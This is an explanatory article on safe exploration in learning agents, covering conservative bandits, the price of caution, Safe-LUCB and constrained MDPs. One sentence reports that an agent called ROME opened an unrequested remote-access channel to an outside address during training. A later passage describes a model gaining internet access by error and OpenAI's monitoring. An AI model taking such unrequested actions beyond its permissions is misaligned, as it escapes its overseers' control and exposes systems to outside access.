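# Is caution a one-time cost or a recurring one for learning agents?

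## What does caution cost a learning agent, and how is the cost counted?

A learning agent is a program that improves at a task by acting, observing the results and adjusting its later choices. It starts with little information, so some of its trials will go badly. People who deploy such agents therefore often add a safety requirement, such as keeping revenue above a minimum, keeping a drug dose below a maximum, or asking a person before doing anything irreversible. Machine-learning researchers call the study of these requirements safe exploration.

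Requiring a learning agent to be cautious has a cost in reward, time or the labour of whoever watches it. It is less clear how that cost changes over a long working life. It could shrink, since an agent that has learned which actions are dangerous no longer needs to be careful with the rest. It could equally last, because a limit can keep ruling out profitable actions long after the agent understands them, and because someone has to keep watch even when nothing goes wrong.

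### Learning by trial

The simplest model of the difficulty is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An agent repeatedly picks one option and sees only that option's reward. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a fictional company, Zonlex, whose manager wants software to choose the content of the firm's landing page. Each visitor is one step, and each click earns a little money. An untried page might earn far more than the current one, but the software can only find out by showing it to real visitors, and a bad page loses clicks in the meantime. Zonlex needs cash and cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. Standard bandit algorithms experiment freely at first and could easily break that rule.

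Wu and colleagues simulated five options, with figures that suit Zonlex well enough. Suppose the present page earns 0.5 per visitor on average, one alternative earns 0.6, and three others earn 0.4 each. The agent's horizon, T, is the number of steps it runs for. Its regret is the reward it misses over those steps compared with a stated benchmark, usually the best fixed choice, which here is the page worth 0.6. If Zonlex never experiments, it misses 0.1 per visitor, for a regret of 1,000 after 10,000 visitors. If it keeps rotating all five pages, it earns 0.46 per visitor on average, for a regret of 1,400. A competent learner beats both by shifting visitors towards the best page as evidence comes in. Wu and colleagues count an agent as learning only if its regret grows more slowly than T. Good agents keep regret to the order of the square root of T, or even the logarithm of T.

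Lost clicks are a mild harm, but agents that act on computers or machinery can do worse while they are learning, even when nobody has asked them to. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during training, a language-model agent called ROME opened a remote-access channel from a cloud server to an outside address, although no prompt had requested it.

### Baselines, limits and slack

Zonlex's present page is a baseline, an option whose performance the company knows and accepts. The 10% rule is a safety limit. Together they require the agent's average earnings to stay at or above 0.45 per visitor at every moment, not just by the end of the year.

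A choice's slack is its distance from the limit. The old page, which is the baseline at 0.5, has a slack of 0.05 per visitor. A poor page falls short of the limit by the same amount, so each visitor who sees the old page offsets one who later sees a poor page. An agent that starts with a poor page breaks the rule on the first visitor.

At Zonlex the reward and the danger are the same quantity, money. In other tasks they are often separate, and choices also have later consequences. The usual model for such tasks builds on a Markov decision process, in which the agent takes an action in some state, collects a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the previous state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the safety cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained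 MDPs* (2025) allows for several such signals, each with its own limit, and the agent must find the most rewarding policy that keeps every signal within its limit.

Limits differ in strictness. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts a policy if its expected total cost over a run is at or below a threshold, so an unlucky run may exceed it. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) imposes the limit on every action. The agent does not know which actions are safe, because that depends on the unknown quantities it is trying to learn.

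Slack, the gap between the safety limit and a policy's average, depends on which policy is measured. For example, a warehouse robot might earn reward for parcels moved and be limited to an average of ten near-collisions per shift. The policy the warehouse already trusts averages six, so its slack is four. The safest policy crawls everywhere and averages one, so its slack is nine. The most productive policy within the limit probably uses the whole allowance, which leaves no slack. A theorem under which more slack makes learning easier therefore gives very different guarantees depending on which policy's slack it uses.

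An agent cannot respect a strict limit from its first action without some prior knowledge. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) explains that when both the costs and the workings of the environment are unknown, the agent cannot tell that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once. The paper accepts a weaker guarantee, that the share of episodes (separate runs of the task) with more than a chosen small violation falls towards zero. *DOPE* (2021) requires safety throughout, so it assumes that the agent begins with a policy already known to be safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) reviews two other solutions. The agent can have a safe fallback action, which is harmless and always available, or a mentor, which is a person or trusted system it can consult a limited number of times.

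All of these aids take work to obtain. Somebody had to establish that the starting policy was safe, perhaps over years of ordinary operation, and the mathematical analysis usually begins after that work is done.

### The price of caution

Caution is not responsible for all of a safe learner's regret, since a reckless learner also wastes steps on bad options. To isolate the part that is due to caution, imagine the same learner facing the same task twice, once with the safety requirement and once without. The price of caution, C(T), is what the safe learner gives up over the whole run of T steps compared with its unrestricted twin. Where the loss is all in reward,

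C(T) = R_safe(T) − R_free(T),

where the two terms are the regrets of the safe and the unrestricted learner against one common benchmark. If the unrestricted learner at Zonlex would miss 300 clicks' worth of income and the cautious one misses 380, the price of caution is 80.

Theorems seldom give this difference directly. They tend to give an upper bound on each learner's regret. If both bounds grow like the square root of T, the difference could be that large too, or much smaller.

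The cost of caution can also be counted in time instead of reward. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a telecommunications company that wants to find the best power settings for its base stations. The company is not concerned with the overall cost of the trials, but service must never drop below a minimum quality. The agent therefore starts with every option turned down to a level it knows to be safe and samples these weakened versions evenly to learn how far it can safely turn each one up. The main search begins only once the best safe setting lies within the region the agent knows to be safe. The guarantee on the total number of trials includes an extra term for this opening phase, which an unrestricted search would skip.

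Third, caution takes effort, human or computational, and a real case can combine this with delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause followed a security incident involving Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and engineers rebuilt research environments to isolate risky work. The company also expanded its automated monitoring, which by its estimate uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the models being monitored, with wide variation between workloads.

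The pause ends, but the monitoring uses more resources with every hour of monitored work. A pause can also recur if something forces another. In September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

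Clicks, weeks and processor hours cannot be added together without conversion rates, and people will disagree about those rates. It is safer to keep a separate running total for each.

### Three ways a total can grow

Whatever unit the cost is measured in, C(T) can follow three patterns as the horizon T lengthens. The total for a one-time cost stops growing or grows only logarithmically, which is slow enough to count as one-time for practical purposes, since the logarithm of T only doubles between 10,000 steps and 100 million. The total for a fading cost grows faster than this, but the average per step still falls towards zero. A standing cost grows in proportion to time, so its average per step does not fall.

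The table gives one example of a one-time cost, two of a fading cost and one of a standing cost. Each cell holds the total, with the average per step in brackets.

| Pattern | C(T) | T = 10,000 | T = 1 million | T = 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-time | 500 | 500 (0.05) | 500 (0.0005) | 500 (0.000005) |
| Fading | square root of T | 100 (0.01) | 1,000 (0.001) | 10,000 (0.0001) |
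| Fading | T to the power 2/3 | 464 (0.046) | 10,000 (0.01) | 215,443 (0.0022) |
| Standing | 1% of T | 100 (0.01) | 10,000 (0.01) | 1,000,000 (0.01) |

At 10,000 steps, the one-time cost of 500 is the largest of the four, and the standing cost of 1% of T is tied for the smallest. The standing cost stays below the one-time cost for any run shorter than 50,000 steps. By 100 million steps, the one-time cost is the smallest of the four and the standing cost is the largest, at 2,000 times as much. The pattern determines which cost is lower in the long run, but the constants determine how many steps that takes. If the one-time cost were 500 million, the standing cost would be lower for any run shorter than 50 billion steps.

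Under these formulas, a second million steps would add nothing, about 414, about 5,874 and 10,000, respectively.

The amortised cost of caution is C(T) divided by T, the average cost per step, which the table gives in brackets. People say that a cost "amortises away" when this average tends to zero. That happens with both one-time and fading costs, so the phrase doesn't distinguish between them. Under the square-root pattern, the average falls a hundredfold between 10,000 steps and 100 million, while the total rises a hundredfold and keeps growing without limit. Whether the growing total matters depends on the unit. A web shop can ignore lost clicks that become ever rarer. But if each unit is a call on a human supervisor, someone has to stay reachable indefinitely, because the calls never stop entirely.

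The pattern alone also doesn't determine when in the run the cost occurs. An agent that knows its horizon may do all its cautious testing first. If told that it will run for a million steps, it might run 10,000 tests at a cost of one unit each and then stop; if told 100 million, it might run 215,443. The testing cost comes at the start of either run, but the total grows as T to the power 2/3, where T is the horizon, so the cost counts as fading. An agent that does not know how long it will run has to keep returning to its tests.

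### What the count leaves out

The pattern of cost can change with the benchmark even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. Suppose Zonlex is so cautious that it never leaves its present page. It then loses 0.1 per visitor forever compared with the best page, which is a recurring cost, but it loses nothing compared with the baseline.

Papers differ in the benchmark they use to measure regret. *Conservative Bandits* uses the best option of all, while *DOPE* and *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* use the best safe option. The second benchmark is a fair test of learning, since no permitted choice could do better on average, but it leaves out any permanent loss from the safety limit itself. An agent's regret against the best safe policy can therefore fade even if the limit permanently lowers its reward.

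The calculation also assumes that the world stays the same. In the Zonlex example, each page's average reward is fixed, so what the agent learns about a page in its first month still holds in its tenth year. If visitors' tastes drift, old evidence becomes outdated and the agent may have to repeat its cautious trials.

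## What does it cost never to fall far below a known baseline?

Zonlex's rule is that average earnings must never drop below 90% of what the old page earns. Wu and colleagues proved that an agent can keep such a rule from the first visitor onwards for an extra loss that grows only logarithmically with the horizon, which makes it a one-time cost. The result depends on the agent being allowed to make up for bad rounds with good ones and being able to tell when it has done so.

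### A budget built from ordinary rounds

Let μ0 be the baseline's average reward per round and α the fraction of it that the owner is prepared to lose. After every round t, the agent must satisfy

(sum of the average rewards of the options played so far) ≥ (1 − α) × μ0 × t.

The sum uses each option's true average, so a run of bad luck with a good page does not break the rule. The budget is the left side minus the right side, and the agent must keep it at zero or above.

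At Zonlex, where μ0 is 0.5 and α is 0.1, each showing of the old page adds its slack of 0.05 to the budget, enough to offset one showing of a page worth 0.4. Showing a worthless page uses up 0.45, the full amount the rule requires per visitor, which takes nine showings of the old page to build up. The page worth 0.6 adds 0.15 each time, three times as much as the old page, so an agent that has found it can easily build up the budget for further experiments.

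### Saving first, or saving as needed

The obvious plan, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to build up a budget before experimenting. The agent calculates the largest regret a standard bandit algorithm might incur over the whole horizon, plays the baseline until the budget covers that regret, and then runs the standard algorithm without restrictions.

Suppose that algorithm's regret after m rounds is at most 3√m (an invented figure). Over 10,000 visitors that comes to 300 clicks, so Zonlex must show the old page to the first 6,000 visitors and misses 600 clicks. Over a million visitors, it must show the old page to the first 60,000 and misses 6,000 clicks. In both cases, the missed clicks are twice the algorithm's regret bound. The penalty is therefore multiplicative, with a multiplier of order 1/(αμ0) in the worst case, and it is a fading cost because it grows only with the square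 root of T.

Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues recommend, alternates between saving and exploring. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", a standard method of exploring. In each round the agent does the following:

1. It takes each alternative's average reward so far and puts a margin of error around it, which shrinks as trials accumulate. The baseline needs no margin, because its value is known.
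2. It picks the option with the highest upper end as its candidate. An option can win because it looks good or because the agent knows little about it.
3. It values all its past rounds, and the candidate, at the lower ends of their ranges, and subtracts (1 − α)μ0 for every round including this one. The result is a pessimistic estimate of the budget.
4. If the estimate is zero or more, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

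An untried page has a lower end of zero, so at Zonlex the first nine visitors see the old page and the tenth sees a new one. A single observation leaves the lower end at zero, so the next nine visitors also see the old page. The agent keeps testing on about one visitor in ten until its estimates improve. Step 3 then revalues all the earlier trials at the new lower ends, and the agent recovers budget it had counted as lost. With the paper's simplest margin formula, four alternatives and a permitted failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a page that averages 0.4 needs about 350 trials before its lower end rises above zero.

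### Why the baseline rounds run out

With high probability, Conservative UCB keeps the rule at every moment and has a regret of order

√(TKL) + KL/(αμ0),

where K is the number of alternatives and L is a factor from the margin of error that grows only logarithmically with T. Standard UCB has the √(TKL) term too. The price of caution is the other term, which is added once instead of multiplying the rest.

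This is because, when the agent falls back on the baseline for the last time, its pessimistic budget is still too small. The earlier baseline rounds each added αμ0 to that budget, but together they have not offset the amount by which the alternatives appear to have reduced it. Any limit on this apparent reduction therefore also limits the number of baseline rounds.

A page below the safety limit spends budget, but UCB stops choosing it after about 4L/Δ² trials, where Δ is its distance from the best page. A page above the limit earns budget and appears to spend it only because of the margin of error. Its earnings grow in proportion to the number of trials m, while the total margin grows with the square root of m. For the page worth 0.6, the apparent spending is at most √(Lm) − 0.15m, which rises to a peak of L/0.6 and then falls. Every page's apparent spending therefore stays below a fixed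 multiple of L.

The proof also gives a more detailed limit on the extra loss. Writing Δ0 for the baseline's distance from the best option and Δi for that of alternative i, it is

(6L/(αμ0)) × Σ Δ0/max(Δi, Δ0 − Δi) + 2(K + 1)Δ0/(αμ0).

The table puts Zonlex's figures into this formula, with the simple margin and a permitted failure probability of 1/T.

| Visitors | L | Most that caution can add to the loss | Loss from never experimenting |
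| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 76 | about 23,000 clicks | 1,000 clicks |
| 1 million | 113 | about 34,000 clicks | 100,000 clicks |
| 100 million | 150 | about 45,000 clicks | 10 million clicks |

The limit only about doubles when the horizon grows ten-thousandfold. But it is useless to a small shop, because with 10,000 visitors Zonlex could keep its old page and lose far less than the limit allows. The formula gives a worst-case limit, and real losses can be much lower.

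The same rise and fall makes saving first workable. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplicative penalty came from a loose analysis. In the invented example, an agent falls 3√m behind the best page after m exploring rounds, but the best page is 0.15 above the limit, so the agent needs a budget of 3√m − 0.15m. This peaks at 15 after 100 exploring rounds and returns to zero after 400. An initial 300 baseline rounds are therefore enough for any horizon, and they lose 30 clicks instead of 600 or 6,000. However, Zonlex would have to know how far the old page is from the best one before testing anything. Without that knowledge, the agent must check its budget as it goes, as Conservative UCB does.

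### Could a cleverer agent avoid the charge?

Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any agent that satisfies the rule, there are some page values for which its expected regret is at least the larger of

K/(51.5 αμ0) and √(KT/51.5),

where 51.5 is a rounded constant. The argument compares two situations that the agent can hardly tell apart. In one, every alternative is slightly worse than the baseline. In the other, one of them is slightly better. Telling them apart takes many trials of every alternative, and when α is small those trials would use up everything the agent may lose. An agent that stays within the rule in the first situation must therefore sometimes miss the better page in the second.

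This lower bound matches the guarantee for Conservative UCB up to a logarithmic factor, so no algorithm can improve on that guarantee by more than that factor across all problems. The bound is less informative about any one firm. For Zonlex, the term containing α is about 1.6 clicks. At 10,000 visitors, that term exceeds the ordinary loss from learning only if α is below roughly half a percent. The bound confirms how the loss from caution depends on K, α and μ0, but leaves a wide range for its size.

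Yang and colleagues tightened the formula from 1/(αμ0) to Δ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)) per option, with upper and lower bounds that agree up to logarithms. For Zonlex, this lowers the result from 20 to 13.3. If the old page were only 0.01 short of the best, it would be 3.3. Caution loses little when the baseline is good, because each round spent on the baseline falls only slightly short of the best option.

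The lower bound applies even if the owner checks the total only on the last day. In practice, checking throughout still hurts performance because it prevents early exploration. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, which used the five pages of the Zonlex example and about 4,000 runs per data point, an algorithm called Unbalanced MOSS had very low regret but broke the rule in the early rounds. Conservative UCB did worse as α approached zero. With α at 0.1 and longer horizons, its average regret per round became nearly as low as that of standard UCB. The averages would also converge if the extra regret per round shrank toward zero while its total kept growing, so the evidence for a one-time cost comes from the theorem rather than the graph.

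### Paying for doubt

In practice, most of the extra regret seems to come from the agent's uncertainty about whether it is keeping the rule. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) tested a version of Conservative UCB that was given the true value of its budget, which no real agent could have, in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*. Its regret was almost the same as that of unrestricted UCB. The ordinary version, which uses pessimistic estimates instead, had much higher regret.

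They made two changes. Their agent counts the rewards it has received, minus a single allowance for luck, instead of valuing each past choice at the lower end of its estimated range. When its favourite option is too risky, it also looks for another promising option that is safe before returning to the baseline. In tests with ten options, α at 0.05 and a million rounds, the two changes together cut regret by more than 51% even on the problem, out of 70, where they helped least.

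An owner can also reduce the extra regret by checking less often. If checks come at known intervals, the agent can explore in between and use the baseline to recover before the next one. Garcelon and colleagues proved that the extra term disappears from the regret bound when the intervals are long enough. Surprise checks remove this advantage because the agent has to be ready for a check in every round.

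Counting the rewards actually received also makes it possible to guarantee with certainty that the rule holds, as Du, Wang and Huang (2021) do in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*. Before each trial, their agent assumes that the trial will earn nothing and goes ahead only if the total would still be high enough. The expected extra loss does not depend on T. The method requires the baseline's reward to be a known constant, or at least to stay within a known range above zero.

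Not knowing the baseline's average in advance matters little for the weaker rule. When Wu and colleagues let the agent estimate it, the 6 in the detailed formula became a 7. An agent that puts separate margins around the baseline and the candidate can count the same estimation error twice. In experiments in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026), putting one margin around the difference between them greatly reduced the number of returns to the baseline.

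### Different visitors, and comparisons instead of scores

The best page for one visitor may be wrong for another. In a contextual linear bandit, a list of d numbers, called features, describes each choice for the current visitor, and the average reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) adapts the budget test to this setting. Its agent, CLUCB, keeps a set of plausible weights, finds the choice that looks best under the most favourable of them, and takes it only if the rule would hold under the least favourable.

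The algorithm's regret has one part from ordinary learning, which grows roughly with the square root of T, and another from caution, which does not grow with T. Caution is therefore still a one-time cost, but Yang and colleagues' bounds for this setting grow with the square of d, the number of features, so ten times as many features can make that cost a hundred times larger.

The pattern can fail if the agent's feedback does not show how well it is doing. Some systems learn by showing a person two options and recording which one they prefer, as developers do when they fine-tune language models on human preferences. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, proved that CLUCB's test, applied unchanged to this setting, can produce regret that grows in proportion to time, even when the agent knows the baseline's value exactly. Comparisons reveal only differences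 in value, so the agent may never learn the overall level, however many it collects. Its pessimistic budget can then stay low, and the poorly chosen safety test turns a one-time cost into a recurring one because the agent keeps returning to the baseline indefinitely.

Retreating to the baseline also teaches the agent nothing here, because comparing the baseline with itself is a coin flip. Deb and colleagues redefined an option's score as its chance of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences between options, and they count the score of the better of the two options shown. The agent can then retreat by pairing the baseline with an option it is still learning about. With these changes, caution in the linear case again adds a cost that does not grow with the horizon.

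### When actions change the situation

A bandit agent that returns to the baseline earns the baseline's usual reward at once. In a task with states, an agent's earlier experiments may have left it in a worse state. Suppose an agent managing a warehouse tries very small orders and runs out of stock. When it returns to the baseline ordering policy, it has to refill the shelves before earnings recover, and until then the baseline may not rebuild the budget.

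*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) bounds the cost of staying close to a baseline. If the task restarts after a fixed number of steps, each episode behaves much like one bandit round, and the number of cautious episodes grows only logarithmically. If the task never restarts, the upper limit on time spent on the baseline grows with the square root of T. The cost per step is therefore guaranteed to fade, though the true cost may be lower than this limit.

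The version without restarts ran on a stock-control problem for 70,000 steps. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. At first the cautious agent followed the baseline, so it did no better. It then gradually mixed in experiments and eventually behaved like the unrestricted learner. It never broke the rule, whereas the unrestricted learner broke it a significant number of times during the first 15,000 steps.

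The proof for tasks without restarts assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, so no mistake can trap the agent for good. The limit on the cost also depends on how long the slowest policy takes to get from one state to another. Garcelon and colleagues left open whether any cautious agent needs this assumption.

### Smaller allowances and hostile worlds

The loss from this constraint is inversely proportional to α, so it is large for an owner who tolerates only a small shortfall. One trial of a worthless page requires (1 − α)/α rounds on the baseline page, which is nine at α = 0.1 and 999 at α = 0.001. At α = 0 the agent can never build up room for a trial, so it stays on the old page forever unless it already knows that an alternative is at least as good.

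Wu and colleagues also considered owners who become stricter as the horizon T grows. If α shrinks like T to the power −a, for some a between 0 and 1, the worst-case extra loss grows like T to the power a. With α = 1/√T, for example, the extra loss grows like √T, so its average per round shrinks toward zero. An owner who will accept only a fixed total loss, however long the run, needs an α of order 1/T, and the extra loss can grow in proportion to T.

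Under a percentage rule, the permitted loss grows with the number of visitors. After a million visitors, Zonlex could be 50,000 clicks behind the old page. *Conservative Bandits* can guarantee a one-time cost partly because of this growth. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that conservative bandits permit regret in proportion to αT, and aims instead for a bounded loss against the baseline.

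How much a bounded loss costs depends on the baseline. Researchers usually study the question with adversarial rewards, which have no fixed averages and may change in whatever way is worst for the agent. Under the percentage rule, the best bound Wu and colleagues could prove on the extra term for such rewards is of order KL²/(αμ0)². This is still logarithmic in T, but at Zonlex it replaces a factor of 20 with 400. They did not know whether the increase was unavoidable. A bounded total loss is harder to achieve, because Tor Lattimore, a co-author of *Conservative Bandits*, proved in 2015 that an agent that sees only the rewards of its own choices cannot keep its loss against one fixed option bounded and also have sublinear regret against all the others.

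*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a baseline that plays every option with some minimum probability, such as a rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move a third of the time. Its agent loses at most one unit relative to the baseline in expectation, and the agent's regret against the best option grows roughly with the square root of T. Playing such a baseline gives information about every option, so the agent keeps learning while it plays safe.

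*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the idea to choices made of parts, such as routes made of roads. The loss against the baseline grows only logarithmically as long as every road lies on some route the baseline uses, even if the baseline doesn't use every route. If its routes leave out some roads, the same protection can force a regret of order T/log T against the best route, which is nearly a constant loss per round.

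### Losses that cannot be averaged

The budget lets nine ordinary rounds offset one disastrous round. A web shop can accept this because clicks are interchangeable, but a hospital cannot justify harming one patient by treating nine others normally. An agent that destroys its equipment may also have no baseline to return to. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that such irreversible damage cannot happen. To limit the harm in any single round, *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) uses a stricter rule that requires every action to earn at least 1 − α of the baseline's reward. The agent then cannot build up a surplus from good rounds, and the argument that limits the number of baseline rounds no longer applies.

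## What does it cost to respect a safety limit from the first step?

If every action has to stay within the limit, an agent may only take actions it can already show to be safe, so it has to start with a small set of these and enlarge it as it learns. Several research groups have proved that an agent can do this and still bring its average loss per step down to zero. Part of the cost of caution is then one-time, and the rest recurs but shrinks per step. How fast the total of this recurring part grows depends mainly on whether the best safe choice lies well inside the limit or exactly on it.

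### Good steps earn no credit

Clinical trials are a natural case for such a strict rule. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, treat each choice as a mixture of treatments and require every patient's expected response to be no more than a fixed amount below that of the best treatment known so far. A learner that earns at least 90% of the baseline in every round also satisfies the rule Zonlex used, which requires 90% only in total. But Zonlex's rule would also let it show a page worth 0.4 as often as its old page, while a floor of 0.45 for every visitor would prevent it from ever knowingly showing that page.

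A limit can also apply to a whole episode. If the warehouse robot may average at most ten near-collisions per shift, a calm morning can make up for a hectic afternoon, but Monday's shift cannot make up for Tuesday's. A limit on the whole shift is too lax when a single step can do the damage. Keeping well clear of a wall does not undo a later collision with it, so *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) adds up every excess over the limit and gives no credit for steps below it. In other tasks, a limit on each step is needlessly strict. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone, which may draw a lot of power for a moment as long as it does not empty its battery.

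A strict limit can make learning impossible. Zonlex's pages are unrelated, so visits to the old page don't show how a new one will perform, and the agent would have to risk falling below the floor to find out. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) therefore assumes that the agent knows one safe action and can blend it with any other. The agent can then try a small amount of a new action and work out from the result what a larger amount would do.

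### Safe-LUCB: explore first, then be careful and hopeful at once

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* introduced the Safe-LUCB algorithm for problems of this kind. An action x is a list of numbers, such as the doses of several drugs. Its average loss is μ·x, a weighted sum with unknown weights μ, and the agent tries to keep this loss low. Its danger is μ·Bx, which must not exceed a limit c. The agent knows c and the matrix B, a grid of numbers that links danger to the same weights. After each action, it observes a noisy measurement of the loss but never observes the danger.

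Because the agent knows roughly how large the weights can be, it knows from the start that some actions are safe. Suppose each unit of a drug adds an unknown amount to a side-effect score, which must stay at or below 10. If doctors know only that this amount is at most 5, they can be sure that any dose up to 2 units is safe. If the true amount is 2, doses up to 5 units are safe, but the doctors have to learn that.

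Safe-LUCB proceeds as follows:

1. For the first T′ rounds, it picks random actions from the set that would be safe under every possible value of the weights.
2. From then on, it estimates the weights before each round and works out which values are still plausible.
3. It keeps only the actions that would be safe under all of these values.
4. Among them, it takes the action that would have the lowest loss under the most favourable plausible value.

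The agent is thus pessimistic about danger and optimistic about reward. With high probability, the true weights stay among the plausible values, and whenever they do, every action the agent takes is safe.

An ordinary optimistic learner always keeps the best action among its candidates, but Safe-LUCB may exclude that action because the agent cannot yet show that it is safe. The paper calls the resulting loss the "regret of safety", and this is the part of the regret caused by caution.

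### With slack and without it

Whether that loss ends depends on Δ, the slack of the best safe action. In the drug example, suppose that a larger dose is always better and that the largest available dose is 4 units. The best dose then scores 8, which leaves a slack of 2. The agent can use that dose once it has shown that each unit adds at most 2.5 to the score.

The error in the agent's estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the opening phase needs on the order of log(T)/Δ² rounds, where Δ is the slack. After that, the best action is always among the candidates, and Safe-LUCB has regret of order √T, the same as the algorithm without a limit. Caution adds only the opening phase, which is a one-time cost, although halving the slack makes it about four times as long.

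If the drug now comes in doses of up to 6 units, the best safe dose is 5 units, which scores exactly 10. An agent that can only show that each unit adds at most 2.1 to the score has to stop at 4.76 units, and one that has narrowed this bound to 2.01 has to stop at 4.98. No finite number of trials gets the agent to 5 units.

The proof for this case limits the shortfall in each later round to a multiple of 1/√T′. A longer opening phase wastes more rounds at the start but makes every later shortfall smaller. With all constants set to one, the total loss is

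T′ + T/√T′,

which is smallest when T′ is (T/2) to the power 2/3. The table shows the result for three horizons.

| Rounds (T) | Opening phase (T′) | Later shortfall | Total | Average per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 292 | 585 | 877 | 0.088 |
| 1 million | 6,300 | 12,599 | 18,899 | 0.019 |
| 100 million | 135,721 | 271,442 | 407,163 | 0.004 |

Both parts of the upper bound on total loss grow as T^(2/3), so the average loss per step still shrinks toward zero as T increases. But the bound grows faster than the √T loss of ordinary learning.

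The better guarantee, √T, applies only when the safety limit excludes no action better than the best safe one. It requires the best safe action to have some slack, and Safe-LUCB assumes that the agent can blend any two actions. If a better action lay beyond the limit, the agent could move slightly towards it from the best safe action and earn more reward while staying safe, so the starting action would not have been the best safe one. When the limit does exclude better actions, the T^(2/3) guarantee applies.

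The agent must also know the slack, or at least a lower bound on it, to decide how long to explore. Otherwise it has to plan for the worst case. The paper offers a modified version that estimates the slack during the opening phase and stops exploring early if the estimate allows. In simulations with positive slack, this version did better than planning for the worst case, but its only guarantee is the worst-case one. Skipping the opening phase led to much higher regret in one of the simulated problems.

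### Can an agent do better than T^(2/3)?

Safe-LUCB does much of its learning about danger in a separate phase that earns little reward. An agent can avoid this phase if each action also provides evidence about its own danger. In the problem that Pacchiano and colleagues study, the agent observes two noisy signals after each action, one for reward and one for danger, each with an average between 0 and 1. It knows a safe action with reward r₀ and danger c₀, where c₀ is below the limit τ.

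When the agent cannot yet show that the best action is safe, it can still show this for some blend of that action with the known safe one. The less it knows about the best action's danger, the more of the safe action the blend must contain, and the more reward the agent gives up. To compensate, the algorithm enlarges the bonus that optimistic learners add to the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions. It multiplies the usual bonus by

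1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀).

With a bonus of this size, the blend's estimated value is at least as high as the best action's true value. The action the agent chooses is then either nearly as good as the best one or overestimated because the agent is unsure about it. If it is overestimated, trying it reduces the uncertainty.

The resulting regret bound is the unrestricted algorithm's bound multiplied by the same factor. It grows with √T, up to logarithms, even if the best action is exactly at the limit. If the known safe action earns 0.5, the factor is 11 with a slack of 0.1 and 21 with a slack of 0.05. This formula uses the slack of the known safe action, whereas Safe-LUCB's theorem uses the slack of the best action. Under this bound, the loss from caution fades over time but can be many times larger than the loss from ordinary learning.

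Khezeli and Bitar also obtain a regret of about √T, but for a simpler reason. Their limit is a floor on the reward itself, set below the baseline. The best mixture of treatments does at least as well as the baseline, so its reward is always above the floor.

These results do not settle the problem Safe-LUCB addresses. In that problem, an action x gives evidence about μ·x, but its danger is μ·Bx, which can depend on different weights. Suppose B swaps two drugs, so that the danger of the first depends on the weight that determines the loss from the second. The agent then learns nothing about the first drug's danger by trying that drug, however often it does so, and has to try the second drug in other rounds to find out.

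Pacchiano and colleagues note that their rate carries over to Safe-LUCB's problem only in special cases, such as when B leaves every action unchanged and the agent can blend all actions. But in that case the limit applies to the loss itself. Doing nothing has zero loss, so the best action has a slack of at least c, and Safe-LUCB's own √T theorem already applies. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* left open whether any algorithm could improve on T^(2/3) without slack. Pacchiano and colleagues' comparison neither improves on T^(2/3) for the general problem nor shows that no algorithm can.

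### Starting from a trusted policy

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent has to judge whole policies instead of single actions. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) consider a task of K episodes of H steps each, with a limit τ on the expected total cost of every episode. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a policy whose expected cost c₀ is known to be below τ.

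At first, the agent has too little data of its own to confirm that even the trusted policy is safe. It adds a margin for error to every cost estimate and uses these to calculate the trusted policy's highest plausible cost. It runs this policy until that figure falls below the midpoint between the policy's average cost, c₀, and the limit, τ. For the warehouse robot, whose trusted policy averages six near-collisions against a limit of ten, the midpoint is eight.

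Once the pessimistic figure for the trusted policy is below eight, policies that differ from it slightly have pessimistic figures below ten. Among all policies with pessimistic figures below ten, the agent chooses the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. It updates its estimates after each episode, so the set of permitted policies tends to grow. With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, though the actual count on an unlucky shift may still exceed it.

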